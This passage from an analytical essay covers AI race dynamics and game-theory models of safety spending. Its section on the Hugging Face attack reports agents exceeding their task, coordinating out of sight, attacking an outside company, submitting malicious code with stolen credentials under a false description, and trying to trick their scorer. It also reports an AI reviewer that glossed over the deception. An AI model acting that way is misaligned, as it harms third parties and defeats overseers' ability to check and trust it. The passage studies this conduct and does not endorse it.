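Even AIs that stay loyal to their owners could be drawn into the war that Christiano describes. Thiessen observes in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* that an AI guarding a house can't just wait for attacks, since another AI could cut off the electricity or destroy its processor with a laser. To protect the house, it would have to watch and control a large part of the world outside. The neighbour's AI would have to do the same, and each would see the other's precautions as a threat. This is a *security dilemma*, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

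### The attack on Hugging Face

There is now evidence about how present-day AI agents behave when they discover each other without permission, though nobody can observe how superintelligences treat one another. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyzes around 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

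The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they wanted to know how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave an interest in the scorer as a reason, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. AI tools sorted these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely. The agents believed the scorer would look for signs of cheating in their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

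Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. An investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

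It is fairly clear that keeping copies of one developer's models in separate compartments and giving them separate tasks did not make them independent. About 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that relied on such copies to report each other would be close to the case in which ten checkers are worth one. This finding needs some caution, because a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigators did not examine how far that training explains the agents' behaviour, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

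The incident is much weaker evidence about rival superintelligences, because the agents all wanted to beat the same scorer and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, but in most cases agents gave information away freely. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that want incompatible things but cooperate because each can verify the other's promises, and the incident didn't test that. The agents' methods for establishing trust were also rather primitive. They began to sign messages cryptographically only after one accidentally impersonated another, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Another announced a risky step and allowed about forty seconds for objections before going ahead.

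The incident also did not test Christiano's argument, because no group of agents stood to gain by getting ahead of another. Researchers could better test either argument by putting models from different developers in a setting where each could gain at the others' expense, and observing whether they fought, struck a deal or reported each other.

The investigation was itself a small test of one AI checking another. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, read most of them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer, asked to look at the case, suggested that the first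 reviewer might have overstated the problem, since the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the board.

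## Whether AI development is a race, and of what kind

Two rival superintelligences could appear within weeks of each other only if two developers or two states had kept pace until then. Many people in Washington and in the AI companies believe that such a contest is already under way, and treat it as a reason to hurry. They are claiming both that the competitors are hurrying and that hurrying serves a competitor's interests, but the first claim can be true even if the second is false.

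### What makes a race

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that AI development differs from a classic arms race. In a classic arms race, two enemies keep buying weapons because either would lose a war if it stopped alone. Neither gains on the other, and both end up poorer. This model assumes that a weapon benefits whoever builds it. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a side can lose by rushing.

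Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but any who want a prize are making a mistake. She also imagines the people of several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, anxious to get one before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and seeing other cities haul them in doesn't help anyone find out.

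*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing if its decisions about the most advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. Such an actor will refuse to slow itself down and will try to slow its rivals. The paper adds that a race needs a finishing line, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finishing line. If AI spreads gradually through armies and economies, a country in second place can catch up, and there is much less urgency to be first.

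### Three games with the same prizes

Whether a state should expect to gain by racing depends heavily on how likely it thinks the winner is to lose control of its AI. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose to race or hold back, and their outcomes are given invented scores. If both hold back, each scores 6, because they share the benefits of slower development. A state that wins and keeps control scores 10, and the other scores 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner loses control of its AI, both score −20. The first number in each cell is A's expected score.

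Suppose first that the winner is certain to stay in control.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The two states are in the same trap as the rival AIs that ruin the Earth by hurrying. Both states race and each gets a payoff of 5, although each could have had 6 if neither had raced.

Now suppose the danger comes from states rushing to beat each other. A state that races alone has time to be careful and always keeps control of its AI, but if both states race, the winner loses control 40% of the time.

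| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | −5, −5 |

The game of chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If an AI race is a game of chicken, each state wants to race if the other holds back, but to hold back if the other races. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop, and disaster follows if both commit themselves to racing.

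Finally, suppose the danger comes from the technology itself, so that the winner loses control 20% of the time whether or not it had a competitor.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can abandon the other to chase a hare. Political scientists also call this a trust dilemma. In an AI race with this structure between two rivals, A and B, A does best to hold back if B does, but does better to race if B races, because A then faces the danger anyway and might at least win.

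If a racing state is equally likely to lose control of its AI with or without a competitor, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when that probability passes about 13%. At 10%, racing alone still has an expected payoff of 7, compared with 6 for mutual restraint. Scoring the catastrophe at −100 instead of −20 lowers the threshold to just under 4%.

Expert opinion falls on both sides of these figures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as permanent loss of control. Axios reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Two advisers who agree about the prizes and about their rival could still recommend opposite policies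 if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%.

Roussel and colleagues' preprint fixes the risk of racing at 15% and varies how bad a loss of control would be. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt. Above that range, each state should pause whatever the other does. A pausing state in the model still beats an equally capable racing state about 18% of the time, so "pausing" here means continuing with great caution.

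The model also includes unequal states, which the three tables leave out. A leader may be far enough ahead to pause safely, but the state behind may then take the opportunity to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It means that restraint by the leader may not be enough to prevent a race.

### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes two responses to the fear that somebody will build a machine that seizes the world and destroys humanity. One is to build another machine that seizes the world first without destroying it. The other is to try to stop people from building such machines, an obvious option that Grace thinks deserves at least some consideration. Her essay in *Time* compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons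 that Bob might sprint, so it would be safer to sprint first and more carefully than Bob.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of those who want the United States to race and try to show, more formally, that the same premises make racing a terrible idea. The premises are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.

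If both premises are true, an American project threatens China and Russia with permanent subjection, and they may go to war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could avoid this risk, and find a flaw in each:

- Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and America has no reason to hurry.
- It might keep the project secret. But the data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably give it away, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
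- China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

They take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall, but they claim that it is more likely and more harmful if the first premise is true. To leap past every other state's army and AI, a system would have to improve extremely quickly, and methods of control that worked a few months earlier might no longer work. Losing control of such a system would also do the most harm, because it could defeat any army.

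Even if the United States won the race, it might lose the democracy it was racing to protect. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign ones. A company, a project leader or a faction in the security services could use that advantage to stage a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that states are in a stag hunt. They score mutual restraint at 10 for each state and mutual racing at 1, while a state racing alone gets 2 and the state that holds back gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the stag hunt above, where the winner loses control 20% of the time, it would need to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. An agreement requires less trust when the technology is more dangerous, so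 if the risk were 50%, the government would need to be only about 19% sure.

Arms control often fails when inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general. Training it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see, and the economy does not depend on it, since nobody has built it yet. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites, or with far fewer chips.

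The argument depends greatly on what governments want. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing by racing against a rival that is holding back, so even a small risk would deter it. A state that wants supremacy may prefer to race while its rival holds back, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma. Many people do want supremacy. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority", and Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance".

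*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of why even a government that wants only to survive might build a superintelligence. The United States is about to finish one and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination at least as bad as a loss of control. It therefore builds, exposing all of humanity to a 10% risk to avoid a 20% risk to itself. If an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the United States would not build. The dispute about racing is therefore partly about whether anyone can lower that chance.

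### What a race could cost the United States

Rendall and colleagues addressed the American case directly in October 2026, and warned of three risks: being overtaken, war and loss of control.

At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. This alone is a weak argument against racing, because a government that fears being overtaken may speed up. The argument is stronger if American effort also speeds up China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' defences are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only the top level would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state, so China might steal a model that an American laboratory had spent billions on.

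A race could lead to war even if nobody intended to strike first. AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles and planes, and researchers measure them badly, so two governments might each expect to win a war. Rendall and colleagues also think a race would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

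In an AI race, unlike earlier arms races, competitors could lose control of the weapon itself. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Officials who think that way might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. If four projects each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 34%.

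If there are many projects, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone. But a single careful project can also help everyone, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want states to publish solutions to alignment for the same reason. A government could do this without a treaty, and doing so would make sense in all three games.

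### The case for racing

On 8 September 2026, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for restraint, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made his remark about the Chinese not pausing. According to Axios, he added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." President Trump also played down calls for a slowdown that month. He declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote.

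A serious argument for racing is that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the country that comes second could be permanently subjected to a foreign government. An authoritarian winner might abolish elections everywhere and use AI to watch everyone. A country that stopped alone would still face the danger of a rival's AI escaping control, and would have given up its chance to influence how that AI was built.

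Supporters of racing also dispute how much a slower pace would improve safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, summarize the argument that researchers may need highly capable systems to learn how to align them, and that those systems may do much of the alignment research themselves. On this argument, slowing AI development would also slow safety work and delay cures and economic growth.

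Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader can spend part of its lead on safety is probably the best of these. A laboratory six months ahead could stop for five months to test its system and still finish first, but one a week ahead could not. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, a careful developer with a long lead may be safer than ten developers finishing together.

A lead long enough to allow a delay for safety may also frighten a rival into attacking, as Katzke and Futerman describe. To use its lead for safety, the leader would also have to know how long that lead was, prevent theft of its technology from erasing it, and be willing to stop despite pressure to continue.

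The argument that safety work needs advanced AI has a similar weakness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing makes AI improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Much of this research tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. When a system fails, the test protects people only if the developer can stop, and a race makes stopping harder.

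They also revise the payoffs, but this changes less than they suggest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a government that fears its rival will race would race too. To make restraint strictly better against a rival that holds back, they would have to lower the payoff for racing alone further, to reflect the danger of losing control.

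Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. They think no state is ever in that position, because a state's restraint makes its opponent less likely to race.

Of the three games, Bessent's reasoning is correct only in the stag hunt, where America should race if China will race and hold back if China will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, China's intentions are irrelevant, because America does better by racing whatever China does. In chicken, China's refusal to stop would be a reason for America to hold back. But the stag hunt is also the game in which both countries would keep an agreement if each trusted the other.

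### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, has looked for evidence that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in Chinese public rhetoric or in what is known about investment and the concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public does and benefit from policies aimed at beating China. They suspect that some of those lobbying believe what they say and that others are exaggerating.

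Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw other signs in July 2025 that no AGI race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and developers were releasing many of their best models for anyone to download. States that believed world domination was at stake would be unlikely to allow this. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still did not see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

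China's official AI plans are ambitious, but a government could pursue their goals without trying to be the first to build a superintelligence. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting industry, public services and consumers to use AI.

The best evidence that China is also racing is a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence announced by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, and backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the plan to argue that a pause by America alone would give China an enormous advantage. Wu's ambitions are not state policy, and much of the $53 billion could go to ordinary cloud computing. But much of the evidence that America is racing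 also consists of statements by company leaders, and it would be inconsistent to count those and ignore Wu's.

Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, the lack of visible signs is some evidence against a secret programme. The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want superintelligence and that the state wants to lead in AI, but it does not yet show that the state is organising its efforts around reaching superintelligence first.

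By the same standard, the United States is not racing consistently either. A racing state would try to hold its rival back, but the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Talk of a race could still start one. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will feel compelled to compete if the American account of a race becomes widely believed. In the stag hunt, a small loss of trust might be enough. A government that thinks its rival is 80% likely to hold back should hold back too, but if speeches and headlines lower its estimate to 60%, it should race. Officials in Beijing who read Bessent's remark have to estimate how likely Washington is to hold back.

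## Models of how competition changes safety spending

In a stag hunt or a game of chicken, a state can only race or hold back, but real developers have many choices in between. They can test a new system for a week or six months, and give their safety researchers 2% of their computing power or 20%. Several economists and AI researchers have modelled how competition affects such choices. *Safety investment* is the time, money and computing power a developer spends on making a system safe, and the delay it accepts to do so. In most of the models, investing more in safety lowers a developer's chance of finishing first. The numbers in the models are mostly invented or taken from forecasts, so the models are better at showing which assumptions make a race dangerous than at estimating how dangerous the real one is.

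### Why a narrow lead means little safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest and best known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

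A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe win than its own. At *e* = 0 the team values both equally, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gains by undercutting unless

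*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Second team's payoff if it lets the leader win | Second team's payoff if it undercuts | Risk of disaster |
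|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

In the second row, the leader would prefer to be completely safe. But the second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is better for it than the 0.5 it would get if the leader won safely. The leader would respond by cutting its own safety a little, and the second team would cut again. They stop at a *Nash equilibrium*, with the leader at 0.4 and the second team at 0.2, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both teams are worse off than if they had been completely safe, since the leader's payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and the second team's from 0.5 to 0.2.

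Anything that makes losing less painful lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms that might agree in advance to share extreme profits. If sharing lowered enmity from 1 to 0.5, a firm leading by 0.2 could double its safety. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

### More teams and more information

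Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. They then compare three cases that differ in what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. AI researchers in 2013 were in a similar position, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. These effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). In the second case, a team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In the third, every team knows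 all the teams' capabilities, and the leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*.

With µ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race closer. The average gap between the best two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so when µ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, and a leader with a smaller gap can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. Information is harmful because a team that knows it is weak or in a close race cuts its safety to improve its chances of winning. A team that knows neither its own strength nor how close the race is has to choose a safety level that makes sense on average.

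Both results have exceptions. More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge if skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

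A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams in the paper's model choose their level of safety once and never change it. A laboratory whose leaders came to believe that their current work could kill everyone might suddenly spend far more on safety, in which case knowing its own progress would reduce the risk. This objection seems right, and it weakens the case for keeping developers ignorant of their own progress more than the case for keeping them ignorant of each other's.

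### When regulation helps developers and when it holds them back

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers as copying whoever is doing well. This avoids the strong assumption that teams calculate their best choice. Safe developers take precautions and move slowly, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The strategy that earns more spreads through the population, as a useful trait does in evolution.

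In a short race, nearly all the gains come from the final prize. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and so earn 1.5 times as much per year of effort. Two safe developers split the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers get 0.75 each if they avoid a setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.5 if it avoids a setback, and the safe one gets nothing.

Developers as a group are then better off being safe if the risk of a setback is above 33%. But in a population divided equally between the two strategies, the unsafe strategy earns more, and so spreads, unless the risk is above 78%. Between those figures, a rule that made everyone take precautions would help the developers themselves. Below 33% it would prevent risks worth taking, and above 78% safe behaviour would spread without it. In long races, where developers earn most of their money from products along the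 way, Han and colleagues find that society would sometimes benefit if developers took more risks than they choose to.

The thresholds are based only on the developers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues report similar results when a setback hits every developer, but a catastrophe that killed bystanders would justify regulation at a much lower risk than these thresholds.

### Dividing the industry among more firms

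*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Each firm expects to gain from AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

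A much cruder example than their model shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share *x* of its resources into speed. Its chance of finishing first is its share of all the firms' speed, and if it finishes first, the risk of disaster is *x*. If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is 1 and the other firms' payoffs are 0. If there is a disaster, every firm's payoff is −1.

If all *n* firms start with the same *x*, a firm that moves a little more into speed raises its chance of winning by (*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) for each unit it moves. Winning is worth 1 − *x* more to it than losing, because the danger is the same whoever wins. But the move also makes its own win more dangerous. The firm wins with probability 1/*n*, and a disaster would then both take away the prize and cause damage, so each unit it moves creates an expected loss of 2/*n*. Setting the expected gain equal to this loss gives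 *x* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

| Firms | Risk of disaster | Value of the race to each firm | Value to a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |

With five firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and barely reduces the danger, since the other four still run a 27% risk. Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms in this position still race "because other firms are racing". Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because common rules would relieve the pressure on each of them. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe while spending billions on AGI can therefore be sincere.

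The effect of limiting computing power also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but more dangerous if there are many. A government that restricted chips when there were only two or three developers might therefore delay AGI but make it less safe. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to slow down.

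The result about fragmentation depends on total resources staying fixed. But new competitors bring in new investors, and if two laboratories merged, some of their funders might put their money elsewhere. The critical number is also hard to use in policy, since nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below it.

### Two firms that can pause

Real developers watch each other for years and can change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between a complete pause and full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than a firm at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within the level that safety research can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster that would end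 both firms' profits could strike at any time.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the hazard (the chance of disaster per year) is a constant λ whenever the leader is beyond the safe level. A firm that slows alone to the pace of safety research gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. If both firms slow down, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival also takes fewer of its customers. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

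Suppose a year of AI development at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and a firm doing safety research develops AI at half that speed. If both firms slow down, each then loses 5% of its profits a year, while a firm that slows down alone loses 10%.

- If the hazard is below 5% a year, both firms race, and no promise to pause together can last.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
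- Above 10%, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier. The situation is more worrying when the danger in any one year is small. A hazard of 4% a year adds up to a 55% chance of disaster over twenty years, but it is too low to stop either firm.

In the middle region, as in a stag hunt, both firms prefer mutual restraint, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5% less if it waits for a rival that will race whatever happens. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because firms then give up less growth by staying within its limits. If *g* rises from half of full speed to nine-tenths, the thresholds fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%.

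Restraint also depends on how far the leading firm's AI already exceeds what safety research can handle. If the gap is large, a pause would take a long time to close it, and the firm's existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. The leader would therefore keep racing, even if it would have paused with a smaller gap.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, after some delay. It can race in secret during the delay and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. If both firms also discount future profits by 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which restraint can survive:

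| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.1% | 2.4 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 7% | 4.7 years |

When the hazard is barely high enough to support restraint, a few months of secrecy are enough to end that restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think independent evaluators working inside the laboratories could reduce this problem by reporting progress before release.

The model has only two firms, and both know exactly how dangerous their systems are. Real developers disagree about the hazard. If the hazard is 7% but one firm believes it is 3%, that firm will race and the other may have to follow. In the model, safety research also advances at the same rate however much the firms spend on it, so the model covers decisions to pause rather than safety budgets.

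### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. Two players are each ready to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first player to deploy wins a prize, *V*, and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both players lose *D*. (In the full model, the second player can also receive a share of the prize.) The payoffs are:

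- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys if *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

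Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster costs 1,000. A player who expects the rival to deploy otherwise will deploy for any prize above 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only for prizes above 262.5. If the prize is 100, deploying first has an expected value of −130, but letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −200. A worse disaster widens the suicide region, the range between the two thresholds, because it raises the second threshold without changing the first.

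Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike survives, so waiting has a payoff of about zero. If π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, the state strikes only if the gain is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With the same numbers, this threshold is 262.5, and it rises as nuclear war becomes more destructive. Waiting doesn't protect a state in Tan's AI race, because the rival deploys anyway.

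Slightly weakening that assumption changes the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival would hold back too, and that waiting has a payoff of zero if it does.

| Cost of disaster | Prize needed if the rival is certain to deploy | Prize needed if there is a 10% chance it holds back | Prize that makes deployment worthwhile in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
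| 10,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

In the third column, the size of the disaster does deter players. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says the results differ because their players decide whether to start a race, while his are already in one. But even in the middle of a race, developers rarely know for certain that a rival will deploy a dangerous system immediately. Tan also compares deploying now with losing now, and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. A player who could work on safety for another month before the rival was ready would have a reason to wait.

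The players also cannot make their own systems safer than their rival's at the moment of decision. In the example of firms dividing resources between speed and safety, each firm controls how dangerous its own win would be, and the size of the disaster affects how it divides its resources. If each of two firms would lose 9 instead of 1 in a disaster, they cut the share of resources they put into speed from 20% to about 5%.

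In Tan's most troubling result, a player may deploy its AGI because it thinks that AGI is safer than its rival's. In the example where a disaster lowers a player's payoff by 1,000, suppose the player believes its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 79%. The one-point difference is worth 10 to the player, which offsets the 10 it loses by deploying, so it would deploy even without a prize. This motive grows with the size of the disaster. If each player believes its own AGI is safer, both rush to deploy to keep the other from causing a disaster.

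Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make only the player who deploys liable, so that the liability doesn't cancel out. He calculates that the penalty should reach 2*D*, the combined loss of both players. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, but he argues that the threat could still deter developers, since they can't know in advance whether a failure would be that bad. The second remedy is to share the prize. If a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the second player would have to receive about 49% of the prize to close the suicide region, so a modest profit-sharing scheme would do little.

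### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

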